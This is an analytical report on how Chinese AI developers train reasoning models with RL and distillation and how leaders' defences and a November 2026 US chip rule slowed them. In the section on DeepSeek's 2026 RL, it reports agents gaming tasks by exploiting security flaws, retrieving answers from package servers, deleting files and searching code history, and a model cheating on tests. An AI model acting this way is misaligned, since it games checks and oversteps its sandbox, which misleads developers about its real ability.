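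Fine-tuning a model on its own rare successes can make harder problems usable for RL. Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems and its model solves each one in 1% of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, it gets about 1,280 correct answers, covering about 720 of the problems. If fine-tuning on these answers raises the success rate to 5%, another round of the same size gives 6,400 correct answers and covers nearly every problem. If fine-tuning on those raises the rate to 20%, almost all the problems pass Microsoft's filter and normal RL can begin.

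The two rounds take 256,000 attempts. A good teacher would need only a few thousand, but 256,000 is only a twentieth of the roughly 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's first large RL run. If the model solved each problem once in 10,000 attempts, the first 1,280 correct answers alone would take 12.8 million attempts, more than twice as many as that whole run.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's first large reinforcement learning run produced R1-Zero, the first clear demonstration that a model could learn to reason at length without a teacher's examples. DeepSeek started with the base model of DeepSeek V3, which had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned, and gave it a short instruction to reason first and then answer. The model trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, drawn from about 208,000 different questions.

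On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens. It began to go back over its steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer late in the run, the scores jumped again.

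R1-Zero also had serious faults. It mixed Chinese and English within one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did badly outside mathematics, science and code. DeepSeek therefore trained the better-known R1 in several stages:

- It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style.
- It ran RL, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
- It fine-tuned again, on selected answers and on material that did not involve reasoning.
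- It ran RL a second time, now also rewarding helpful and safe answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the worked examples | R1 after the first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
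| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero beat the final R1 on the Chinese olympiad and on GPQA, and almost matched it on AIME. R1's extra training stages mostly improved programming and instruction following. The model trained on a few thousand worked examples did worse than R1-Zero in mathematics, but it reached 59% on AIME, while R1-Zero needed 5.3 million attempts to reach 77.9%. So good examples, whoever writes them, can replace much of a long RL run, though the run can succeed without them.

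RL was also cheap for DeepSeek. According to a peer-reviewed account cited by Taboga, computing for R1's RL stage cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model. DeepSeek reported most of its costs itself, and later analyses have raised doubts about those figures.

R1-Zero had some indirect exposure to other developers' models. DeepSeek trained its base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also think the mathematical and programming data included a lot of step-by-step reasoning. This helps explain how the base model could solve 15.6% of AIME problems before RL began, which gave RL enough correct answers to reinforce.

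Other researchers repeated the result on a smaller scale. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), RL without worked examples made a range of open base models considerably more accurate. The results depended on how capable the base model was and how hard the questions were, as one would expect if RL needs some early successes. The researchers also suspect that conventional fine-tuning before RL can limit how well a model learns to reason, as Guo and colleagues had argued.

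### Microsoft's attempt to avoid other models' traces

Microsoft set out to train a much larger model without any reasoning traces from other developers. It added no AI-written text to the pre-training data and tried to remove any it had collected. It also left out public training datasets and sites that host them, such as Hugging Face. According to Microsoft AI, the model had seen no reasoning traces before RL began.

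That last claim is hard to verify. R1 showed its full reasoning, and anyone could download it from January 2025. Microsoft's training data includes web pages up to September 2025, PDFs from the web up to December 2025, and books and journals up to March 2026. People had months to post R1's answers online, and no filter catches every one. DeepSeek's experience with OpenAI's text shows that this problem predates the release of reasoning models with visible traces.

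Even if some traces got through, the experiment is relevant to an access cut, because followers who lost their accounts with the leaders would still have the web, including any traces other people had posted there. Microsoft's model shows what a developer can do with web data and its own RL.

Early in development, small numerical errors built up during training until the model's performance collapsed. Restarting from a copy saved before the collapse often didn't help, because the damage had started many steps earlier. Microsoft instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on successful attempts from the run. About a million attempts were enough for the new copy to match the model that produced them. Attempts from several late stages of training worked better than attempts from the final stage alone, probably because they were more varied. Microsoft used the same technique to carry skills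 over to each new base model.

Microsoft also needed a very large supply of problems. It extracted more than 5 million questions with checkable answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums and commercial suppliers, and collected 160,000 competitive programming problems. For software engineering, it turned real changes to public code into tasks, and lost most of them along the way:

| Stage | Tasks left |
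|---|---|
| Code changes from public GitHub repositories | 102 million |
| Suitable changes that came with tests and a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent managed to build a working copy of the software | 2.08 million |
| The original fix turned at least one failing test into a passing one | 745,452 |
| The task still worked when Microsoft checked it again | 265,617 |

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs. Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests, though it was not one of the strongest models available. Microsoft is rich and pre-trained the model on more than 8,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so its success doesn't show that a small follower could do the same.

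### DeepSeek's RL in 2026

By 2026 DeepSeek was training models to use tools over long tasks, which R1 could not do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models through fine-tuning and RL, then merging them into one model by on-policy distillation. Each specialist corrects the new model's work in its own field, such as mathematics or programming.

Its next model, V4.1-Flash, kept this recipe. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it used no new training algorithms and that essentially all the gains in post-training came from more, better and more varied tasks. Each task consists of a problem, an environment to work in and a way to verify the result. DeepSeek builds the coding tasks from its employees' and partners' coding sessions and from popular public repositories, with a series of AI agents doing most of the work:

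1. One agent checks that the software runs and that a program can test it, then chooses a starting point and designs the task.
2. Another sets up the software and the tests in an isolated container, and removes anything that would give the answer away.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors, unfair tests and ways to cheat.
5. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes back for checking.

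For office work, DeepSeek simulates the tools and business systems people use and recreates situations where its model has failed. Staff and outside partners volunteer these cases.

The training used millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments for the agents) at once. DeepSeek runs them separately from its AI chips and fits more than 2,500 on one machine, so a million would need only about 400 machines. Generating the model's attempts and updating the model still require AI chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that the model kept improving as DeepSeek used more compute for RL.

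The agents often tried to cheat. They exploited newly published security flaws and recovered answers from servers that store software packages. Some deleted files and crashed their own environments. DeepSeek counts a crash as a failed attempt. Microsoft's agents also cheated, by searching a repository's history for the fix, so a follower that builds its own RL also has to learn to prevent cheating.

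The table shows DeepSeek's own comparison with its previous small model, with other followers and with the leaders. All scores are percentages.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 54.4 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.7 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
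| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder, science-heavy) | 7.0 | 31.2 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 37.7 | 54.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 1.8 | 15.3 | – | 15.0 | 33.7 | 22.1 |

V4.1-Flash gained about 20 points on DeepSWE and 17 on AutomationBench over V4-Flash. It gained only about one point on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. RL on agent tasks seems to improve how a model works through a task much more than what it knows. V4.1-Flash also has a larger and newer base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

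V4.1-Flash did well on tests where the leaders' scores were already close together and much worse on the newest and hardest tests. DeepSeek attributes the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to expert knowledge that larger models have. The company also claims that V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 31% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 unless most real tasks are easy. Some of the scores may also be too high, because the model found ways to cheat during testing even though DeepSeek had blocked internet access and removed code histories. In a cybersecurity test, for instance, it took Ubuntu software packages apart.

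### Where a frontier model can still come in

RL on a model's own attempts does not make a developer independent if another company's model wrote the tasks or marked the answers. For the two models from 2026, the possible entry points are:

| Stage | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Microsoft removed AI-written text where it found it | DeepSeek removed text by weaker models |
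| Worked examples before RL | None | Used, but DeepSeek does not name their source in its account of post-training |
| Writing tasks | Textbooks, real code changes and suppliers, with unnamed models extracting and rewriting | Unnamed agents, starting from real work and public code |
| Marking attempts | Answer checks, tests, a reward model trained on human preferences, and unnamed AI judges | Checks built into each task, such as tests |
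| Merging skills | Microsoft's own specialists | More than 40 teachers, probably DeepSeek's own |

The largest uncertainty concerns the worked examples. Anthropic's accusations cover DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude in July, two months before DeepSeek described V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's account of post-training neither confirms nor rules out that some of those exchanges went into this model.

The final merging is much less likely to depend on a leader. It uses on-policy distillation, so the teachers must be models that DeepSeek can run itself. DeepSeek notes that the best teacher for a subject may come from a different stage of development, so most of the teachers are probably its own earlier versions and specialist models.

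DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash inside several agent programs, which give a model its tools and instructions. These included multiple versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, but DeepSeek's own model attempted the tasks, so the training needed no answers from Claude.

#### Telling a hard task from a broken one

A stronger model is particularly useful for checking tasks that the follower's model can't solve. If every attempt fails, the task may be too hard for that model, or it may have a wrong answer or a missing file. A solution from the stronger model proves that the task can be solved.

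Followers can get such proof from people instead. A real software repair comes with a fix that worked, so Microsoft runs the tests with and without that fix, and keeps the task only if they pass with it and fail without it. Mathematics problems need more care because textbooks contain mistakes. When Microsoft's strongest solving model usually fails a problem, a judge compares that model's most common answer with the official one, without knowing which is which. If the judge prefers the model's answer, Microsoft drops the problem.

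This works only if the judge is good enough, and a better judge would wrongly discard fewer hard problems. Human sources also contain only problems that somebody has already solved. They give followers behind the frontier plenty to train on, but offer fewer problems at the level of the best models.

#### Marking work that no program can check

A model has to score essays, advice and similar work. Guo and colleagues found with R1 that training for too long on such scores teaches the model being trained to exploit the scoring model. They therefore used preference scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. Microsoft had its judges of writing style use a three-point scale, partly because it was harder to exploit than a finer one.

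A stronger grader might let a follower train for longer before this happens. That would be a reason to use Claude for grading, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did, though it is unclear how much the follower would gain. For R1, DeepSeek managed with its own model, V3, which compared pairs of answers to produce 66,000 examples for training a grader.

### Models that help build their successors

R1's grader is an early case of a follower's model helping to train the next one. DeepSeek now thinks its model is beginning to be able to construct its own training tasks. It rewards the model for tasks that are difficult and correct, then uses the improved model to make more. It also rechecks old tasks whenever a new training run provides fresh attempts at them.

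DeepSeek describes how it builds tasks in enough detail to be credible, and admits that the model's ability is still "far from perfect". But it does not compare these tasks with human-written ones, or estimate how much sooner V4.1-Flash was ready because of them. The rising scores show that training on the tasks works, which is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up.

Microsoft also passes its model's successful attempts to each new base model, which saves repeating old RL but adds no skill that the earlier model lacked. Microsoft's agents that build software environments go further, but fewer than half of the suitable code changes led to a working environment, according to its table of tasks.

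The most independent version of the idea is Absolute Zero, a 2025 experiment in which a model wrote its own tasks, checked them by running code and trained on the results. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), it reached the state of the art in mathematics and programming without outside supervision. The method depends on a program that can run and check every task, so it is much harder to use in law or for writing a business plan. A model that sets its own problems may also keep choosing ones it can already solve.

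Followers' models help them catch up only if they speed up research more than the leaders' models do. Epoch AI points out that the leaders can run more copies of better models for research. In April 2026, it thought the benefit was noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. This could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

### Whether a follower has been first

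V4.1-Flash scored highest on several agent tests in DeepSeek's comparison, including AutomationBench, where it was 4.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek tested the model itself and left Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison. The leaders' models can also often do these tasks, so the higher scores don't show that V4.1-Flash can do something they can't.

Kimi K3 was closer to the overall frontier when it came out in July. Taboga reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No follower's language model has clearly been first to gain a new kind of ability, the way OpenAI's o1 was first to reason at length.

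Followers have been first with some methods. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with GRPO and with a design that reduces the memory a running model needs. V4.1-Flash continues that work and needs about a quarter as much memory per token of a long conversation as V4-Flash. The leaders may have found similar savings without publishing them. Microsoft, which has far more money than DeepSeek, trained MAI-Thinking-1 with a modified GRPO and began with the same instruction DeepSeek gave R1-Zero. A follower that publishes a better method may therefore help richer developers as much as itself.

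## Blocked outputs or lost compute: what slowed followers in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American developers made it harder to train on their models' answers, and in November the US government restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad. By the end of that month, at least one major Chinese model was late. This episode is the closest so far to a real access cut, but it is an imperfect test. Some leaders' models were still accessible, and the chip restrictions came only weeks after the new defences, which makes their effects hard to separate.

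### The leaders' defences

OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked the core of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

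In October Anthropic described its own new defences, which include classifiers that flag suspicious requests. It said early evidence suggested that the defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by about 90% to 99%. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

Outsiders can't check these figures, which also leave out any distillers that Anthropic failed to notice. Even a 99% cut could leave a follower with a useful amount of text. It would shrink Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges over three months to about 1.5 million, still almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. But those examples included R1's complete reasoning, and a model would learn much less from replies without it.

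### Changing teachers

Followers seem to have reacted by switching to other models. On 28 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies these as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's 17 October update of V4.1-Flash. People cited in the reporting said that Anthropic's tighter security had pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

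The Information's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm the story. If it is right, DeepSeek finished its update at most 44 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, the new teacher model, on 3 September. In that case, OpenAI's action against the earlier campaign either came too late to prevent this or missed the accounts involved.

By late November Moonshot had reportedly moved on again, to Google's and Meta's models. A person familiar with the company said that the two firms' latest releases made them attractive substitutes, and that the defences had slowed Moonshot's work (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). DeepSeek may have had similar trouble. Tom's Hardware mentions a report by The Information that the company was now dealing with the tougher defences, but gives no details.

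Moonshot therefore seems to have used at least three sets of teachers in 2026: Claude, then Astra, then the models of Google and Meta. Nobody has said how many weeks it lost to each switch. A developer that changes teachers has to find new ways to get at the reasoning and adapt its training recipe to another teacher's style. The delay was probably modest as long as the next teacher was nearly as good as the last, as Google's models were in November. The events of late 2026 provide no evidence of what would happen if every leader cut off access at once.

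### The chip rule of 19 November

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but for years these companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, published a rule to stop this. It took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a US licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance measures a chip's speed, taking account of the size of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

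Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- Linked data centres that share a workload count as one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary.
- It covers access through intermediaries, including customers that train models on behalf of a Chinese company.
- It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts using them for a covered customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

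The rule requires a licence and is not an outright ban. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain one. VOA reports that guidance issued on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and that the bureau will decide applications case by case. Some Chinese companies may therefore have kept their rented chips throughout 2026.

For 750 H100s, the limit works out at 16,000 units per chip, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, they would need roughly six months to perform the 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's improved R1, and almost three years for GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. A follower could still rent enough chips for experiments, fine-tuning and smaller RL runs, but could not pre-train a competitive new flagship in a reasonable time.

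Renting from several places would not help much with a single large run. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single provider had enough, and its engineers improved the connections between the data centres. Overseas data centres connected this way would probably count as linked.

The rule had an immediate effect on at least one contract. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's B300 chips through an Indonesian data centre, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot was to pay about half the money in advance, when about 15% is typical, which suggests it badly wanted the chips. At the late-October rental price of $7.72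 an hour given by The Business Times, $150 million would pay for about 2,200 B300s for a year. A long contract would probably have bought more.

The price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% by late November, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both are signs that Chinese companies were losing capacity. But the Indonesian chips would have come into use in 2027 at the earliest, so losing them cannot explain a delay in 2026.

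### What Reuters reported on 26 November

The best-known evidence that followers had slowed is a Reuters story about Z.AI and Moonshot. It relies on a few anonymous sources, and some of its main claims come from a single source. The full text is available in a French machine translation on Boursorama, *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*.

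| Claim | Who told Reuters | Event or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Two people | Event |
| Defences against distillation were part of the reason | One of those two | Event |
| The chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later | The person who blamed the defences | Forecast |
| Defences against distillation slowed Moonshot | One person | Event |
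| Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models | The person who said the defences had slowed Moonshot | Event |
| Moonshot's major releases could come 12 months or more apart, instead of six, if it lost all overseas compute | Another person, describing internal expectations | Forecast |
| Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027 | The person who described those expectations | Forecast |

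Z.AI and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

Z.AI's delay was short when Reuters described it. The company had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, so it was running about a month late before the chip rule. The rule might add several weeks or months. On 23 November, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, about the size of GLM-5.5. If the claim holds up, the delay to GLM-5.5 would matter less, but Z.AI has a motive to make it because its flagship is late and it is promoting a replacement.

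Moonshot's expected delay is longer. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule K4 would arrive in January 2027. The company reportedly expects to release it in the middle of that year if it loses all its overseas compute, which would be a delay of about six months. But it has been trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and the licensing system could let it keep some of its current overseas compute.

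### Telling the causes apart

The timing is the best clue to the cause. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule the week the chip rule took effect, and the person who described Moonshot's slowdown blamed defences against distillation. So the chip rule did not cause the delays that had already happened. The longer delays are mostly predictions of what the rule will do.

The forecasts fit well with Kyle Chan's view that blocked outputs slow interim releases while lost compute slows new flagships. Kimi K4 is a new flagship, and the forecast of a six-month delay assumes a loss of compute.

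His distinction doesn't fit the delays that have already happened as well. Three interim releases, DeepSeek's update, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, still came out in October or November, while GLM-5.5, the model that the defences reportedly delayed, is a new flagship. One explanation is that a flagship also needs post-training, and that teachers can supply part of its mid-training data. Another is that DeepSeek and Moonshot found a replacement teacher in time for their updates. A developer that loses a teacher can also release a weaker model on schedule, so release dates alone would not show the damage.

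Followers were already short of compute before the rule. Within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Customers were waiting up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips, and Moonshot was looking for more Nvidia chips to train K4, which it planned to make much larger than K3. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4. Training runs at a new scale often go wrong, and a company might prefer to blame the problems on an American competitor's defences.

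Hardware alone can hold a follower back. In 2025, DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use the chips. The leaders' recent defences against distillation played no part in the delay.

Followers that relied on only one of the two resources are also hard to find. In July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia systems in Thailand to train its models, and of distilling Anthropic's models on a large scale to develop K3. If both accusations are true, we cannot tell from K3's success which mattered more. The late-2026 reports support a delay of about a month at Z.AI, partly because of blocked outputs, and a slowdown of unknown length at Moonshot. They do not measure how much weaker either company's models became.

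### Why compute could matter more

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It started from the premise that a method narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot, because a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold if both benefit equally.

Better algorithms don't clearly pass this test. Scarcity pushes followers to try risky ideas that save compute, but testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and developers use most of theirs for experiments. Some methods, such as the Transformer design, also give larger gains in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay staff more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

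Copying helps both leaders and followers, because leaders read followers' papers and can study their open-weight models. Distillation favours followers more clearly, but Epoch AI thinks it doesn't help them enough to close a tenfold gap.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and learning from a teacher model cuts the compute it needs to a third, its effective disadvantage shrinks from 10-fold to about 3.3-fold.

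| What the follower loses | Compute compared with the leader | Saving from the teacher | Effective disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One tenth | Threefold | 3.3 times |
| Half its compute | One twentieth | Threefold | 6.7 times |
| The teacher | One tenth | None | 10 times |
| Both | One twentieth | None | 20 times |

On these numbers, losing the teacher model sets a follower back as much as losing two thirds of its compute. But a leading follower that does its own post-training probably gets less than a threefold compute saving from the teacher. If the saving is only 1.5-fold, losing the teacher is like losing a third of its compute, and losing half its chips would do more damage.

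Epoch AI did not expect the gap to narrow much over the next two or three years. It guessed that the capability gap had stayed fairly steady because the overall compute gap had too. The leaders were about to get data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies could get more chips mainly by smuggling them, renting them in the cloud and, later, making them in China. The November rule restricts cloud rental. Epoch AI also quotes Tang Jie, whom it describes as the head of Zhipu (Z.AI), as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. The leaders' growing use of AI in their own research could widen it further.

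Epoch AI calls its evidence pretty limited, and a breakthrough in methods could still change the ranking. It also notes that the models trained with the most compute are not always the best. For example, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

### Equal compute in Gan's model

Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as a halted leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader. The follower in his main case, which learns from the leader but has much less research capacity, takes 12 months.

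Catching up takes less than six months because the follower has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. Six months ago the leader had half its present compute, so by Gan's square-root rule its research ran at about 71% of the speed its present compute would allow at the same level of ability.

Without diffusion, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 0.293 ÷ r,

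and r is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's at the same ability. It equals the square root of the follower's share of the leader's compute.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | r | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gan's main follower) | 0.13 | 20.3 months |
| 5% | 0.22 | 14.5 months |
| 10% | 0.32 | 11.3 months |
| 29% (Parrack's estimate for a leading Chinese developer) | 0.53 | 7.6 months |
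| 50% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

Cutting a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a twentieth adds about three months to its lag, and raising it from a tenth to equality shortens the lag by almost seven months.

The model also implies that followers with less compute depend more on the leader. Before the leader stops, a follower that stays exactly six months behind needs diffusion to supply whatever its own research can't. A follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute has to get the 81% in Gan's calibration from diffusion. One with a tenth of the leader's compute has to get about 55%, and one with Parrack's 29% has to get about a quarter. If Epoch AI's tenfold difference is closer to the truth for the leading followers, they probably depend on diffusion much less than Gan's main follower does, and blocked outputs would hurt them less than his main case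 implies.

In a simplified version of Gan's model, a given percentage cut in diffusion hurts the follower about twice as much as the same cut in compute. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, slowing diffusion by 10% and slowing the follower's own research by 10% each add about 0.6 months. But slowing research by 10% takes a 19% cut in compute, because research speed scales with the square root of compute.

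That comparison probably understates the harm from lost chips, because diffusion uses no compute in Gan's model but does in practice. Blocked outputs also affect only part of diffusion, so a 10% loss of teacher data does less harm than the 10% cut in his comparison.

### Chinese chips in 2027

How much the chip rule slows followers depends largely on whether Chinese chips can replace the Nvidia chips they rented. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on both Nvidia and domestic hardware. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. According to Constantin, Z.AI has also partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

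Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, will perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or twice as many on 4-bit numbers, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. That is about 8,000 in the units of the US export rule, or half the figure for an H100, which has been under US export controls since 2022. Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in dense workloads. If that figure also refers to 4-bit numbers, one Rubin matches about 17 Ascends in operations per second. Its memory bandwidth is also about five times as high as the Ascend's. Using more chips can make up some of the difference, but each additional chip has to exchange data with the others and is another part that can fail during a long run.

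Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. He thinks the size of the models China can train will depend on how much work its developers can still get out of the Nvidia chips they have, and on whether Huawei's systems run reliably for long periods.

Chan thinks the real test will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips, and that companies that have already adapted to those chips have a head start. This could reverse the positions of Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI had the late flagship in November but has begun to build capacity the rule does not cover, while Moonshot kept releasing models and now has to replace much of its compute. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, though the change could eventually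 leave China's AI industry less exposed to foreign restrictions.
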